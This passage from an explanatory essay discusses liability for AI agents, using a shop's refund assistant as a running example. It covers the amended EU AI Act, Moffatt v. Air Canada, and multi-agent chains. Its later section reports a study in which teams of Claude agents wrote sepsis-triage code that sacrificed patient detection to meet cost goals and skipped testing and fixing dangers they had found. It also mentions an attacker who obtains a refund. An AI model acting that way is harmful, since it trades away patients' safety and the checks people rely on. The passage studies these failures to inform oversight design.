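Accuracy becomes a legal duty only for high-risk systems. Suppose the shop also uses a model to decide which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. From December 2027, the provider of that system will have to design it for an appropriate level of accuracy and for human oversight. The deployer will have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The shop could still have almost no duties when a model approves a 400-dollar refund, even though strict duties would apply to a 40-dollar instalment plan.

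Companies that supply general-purpose models must give the businesses that build on those models documentation of what the models can and can't do. The documentation should help the shop decide which checks to write, but the duty to provide it doesn't require the model company to check individual refund calls.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also softened a duty concerning staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it well enough, and must now take measures to support that understanding. The shop could do this by teaching the people who approve refunds to compare the request with the order record.

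For sexual imagery, the amended Act does make providers responsible for foreseeable misuse of their systems. The bans cover child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people who haven't consented. A provider can break the bans without intending to produce such images, if its system foreseeably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. The regulation names output controls among the possible safeguards. A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system to produce such images. Lawmakers could extend this approach to other harms, but it works best where a provider can recognise the harm from the output, and a refund call for order 2077 looks the same whether the right customer or an attacker asked for it.

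### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A 2024 Canadian case concerned money lost through a company's chatbot. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada rejected the claim because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's reply had included a link to the page with the correct policy.

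Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, rejected this argument. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. The customer, Moffatt, had no reason to think that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

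On this reasoning, the shop could not treat its assistant as a separate party that made the mistake. If the assistant tells a customer they have 90 days to return a mug when the limit is 30, and the customer waits, the shop may have to honour the longer period. A check on the refund call would not prevent this, since the harm comes from the text in the chat. The shop can reduce the risk by having code write important messages from the shop's records. The code could, for example, take the refund amount in a confirmation from the payment service's response, so that the customer never reads 400 dollars when the shop paid 40.

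The case is less useful for the overpayment itself. In many countries, a company can legally reclaim money it paid by mistake, but collecting 360 dollars from a customer takes time and damages goodwill. For order 2077, the shop could sue the attacker if it could find them.

The decision does not bind other courts, even in British Columbia, and the tribunal had no details of how the chatbot worked. The tribunal also did not consider whether Air Canada could recover the money from a supplier. A company in that position would have to rely on its contract, and under the model providers' terms it would probably recover little.

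### Several agents and several companies

Liability becomes harder to assign when agents from different companies work together. Anita Srinivasan (2026), then a law student, argues that the liability rules now being developed assume a single agent, while products already split a request among agents built by different companies. Governments are also studying this problem. In August 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gave the Australian government a framework for agents that work across organisations.

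Suppose the shop's agent asks a courier company's agent whether a parcel was damaged, and receives `{"damaged":true}`. The answer matches the schema but is wrong, so the shop refunds an undamaged mug. The shop has the order record but not the courier's delivery record, so it can't check this answer the way it checks a price. It could ask for the driver's photograph, or agree in the contract that the courier pays for false reports.

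Agents also do less checking when they share a task, even if they all run on the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to detect at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

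The agents couldn't meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Treatment cost 4,000 dollars and discharge 500, so the average cost per patient was at least 1,445 dollars. The researchers measured how much patient safety each program gave up to save money.

Teams usually gave up more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a model will behave in a team from how it behaves on its own or in a different team.

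The table shows what happened on the sepsis task when the researchers changed how the team worked.

| Change | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Agents review each part of the program, with or without a focus on safety | Did not close it |
| Every programmer is responsible for the safety of the whole program | Did not close it |
| Programmers report safety concerns to the manager | Did not close it |
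| All agents share a group chat | Narrowed it with two models |
| The manager writes a safety document first | Small and inconsistent improvement |
| One programmer is the safety lead and may change any file | Closed it with some models but was uneven with two |
| Safety lead and safety document together | Closed it reliably |

The main cause seems to have been *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data or to fix a danger they had found. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers controlled for whether agents tested the program, found the danger and tried to fix it. A Claude model labelled these behaviours from the transcripts with access to each run's outcome,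 which may have influenced its labels. The explanation fitted the news task less well, and all the agents were Claude models.

The experiments tested software agents, so they are only suggestive about companies. But a refund passes through a similar chain: the model provider, the framework's maintainers, the shop and the payment service each check their own part. Making every programmer responsible for the whole did not solve the problem in the experiments, and a contract clause that asks every supplier to take reasonable care may work no better. The safety lead had the authority to change any part of the program, and the person the shop names for refunds needs similar authority, including permission to rewrite the refund code and to cut off the model's access to the payment account.
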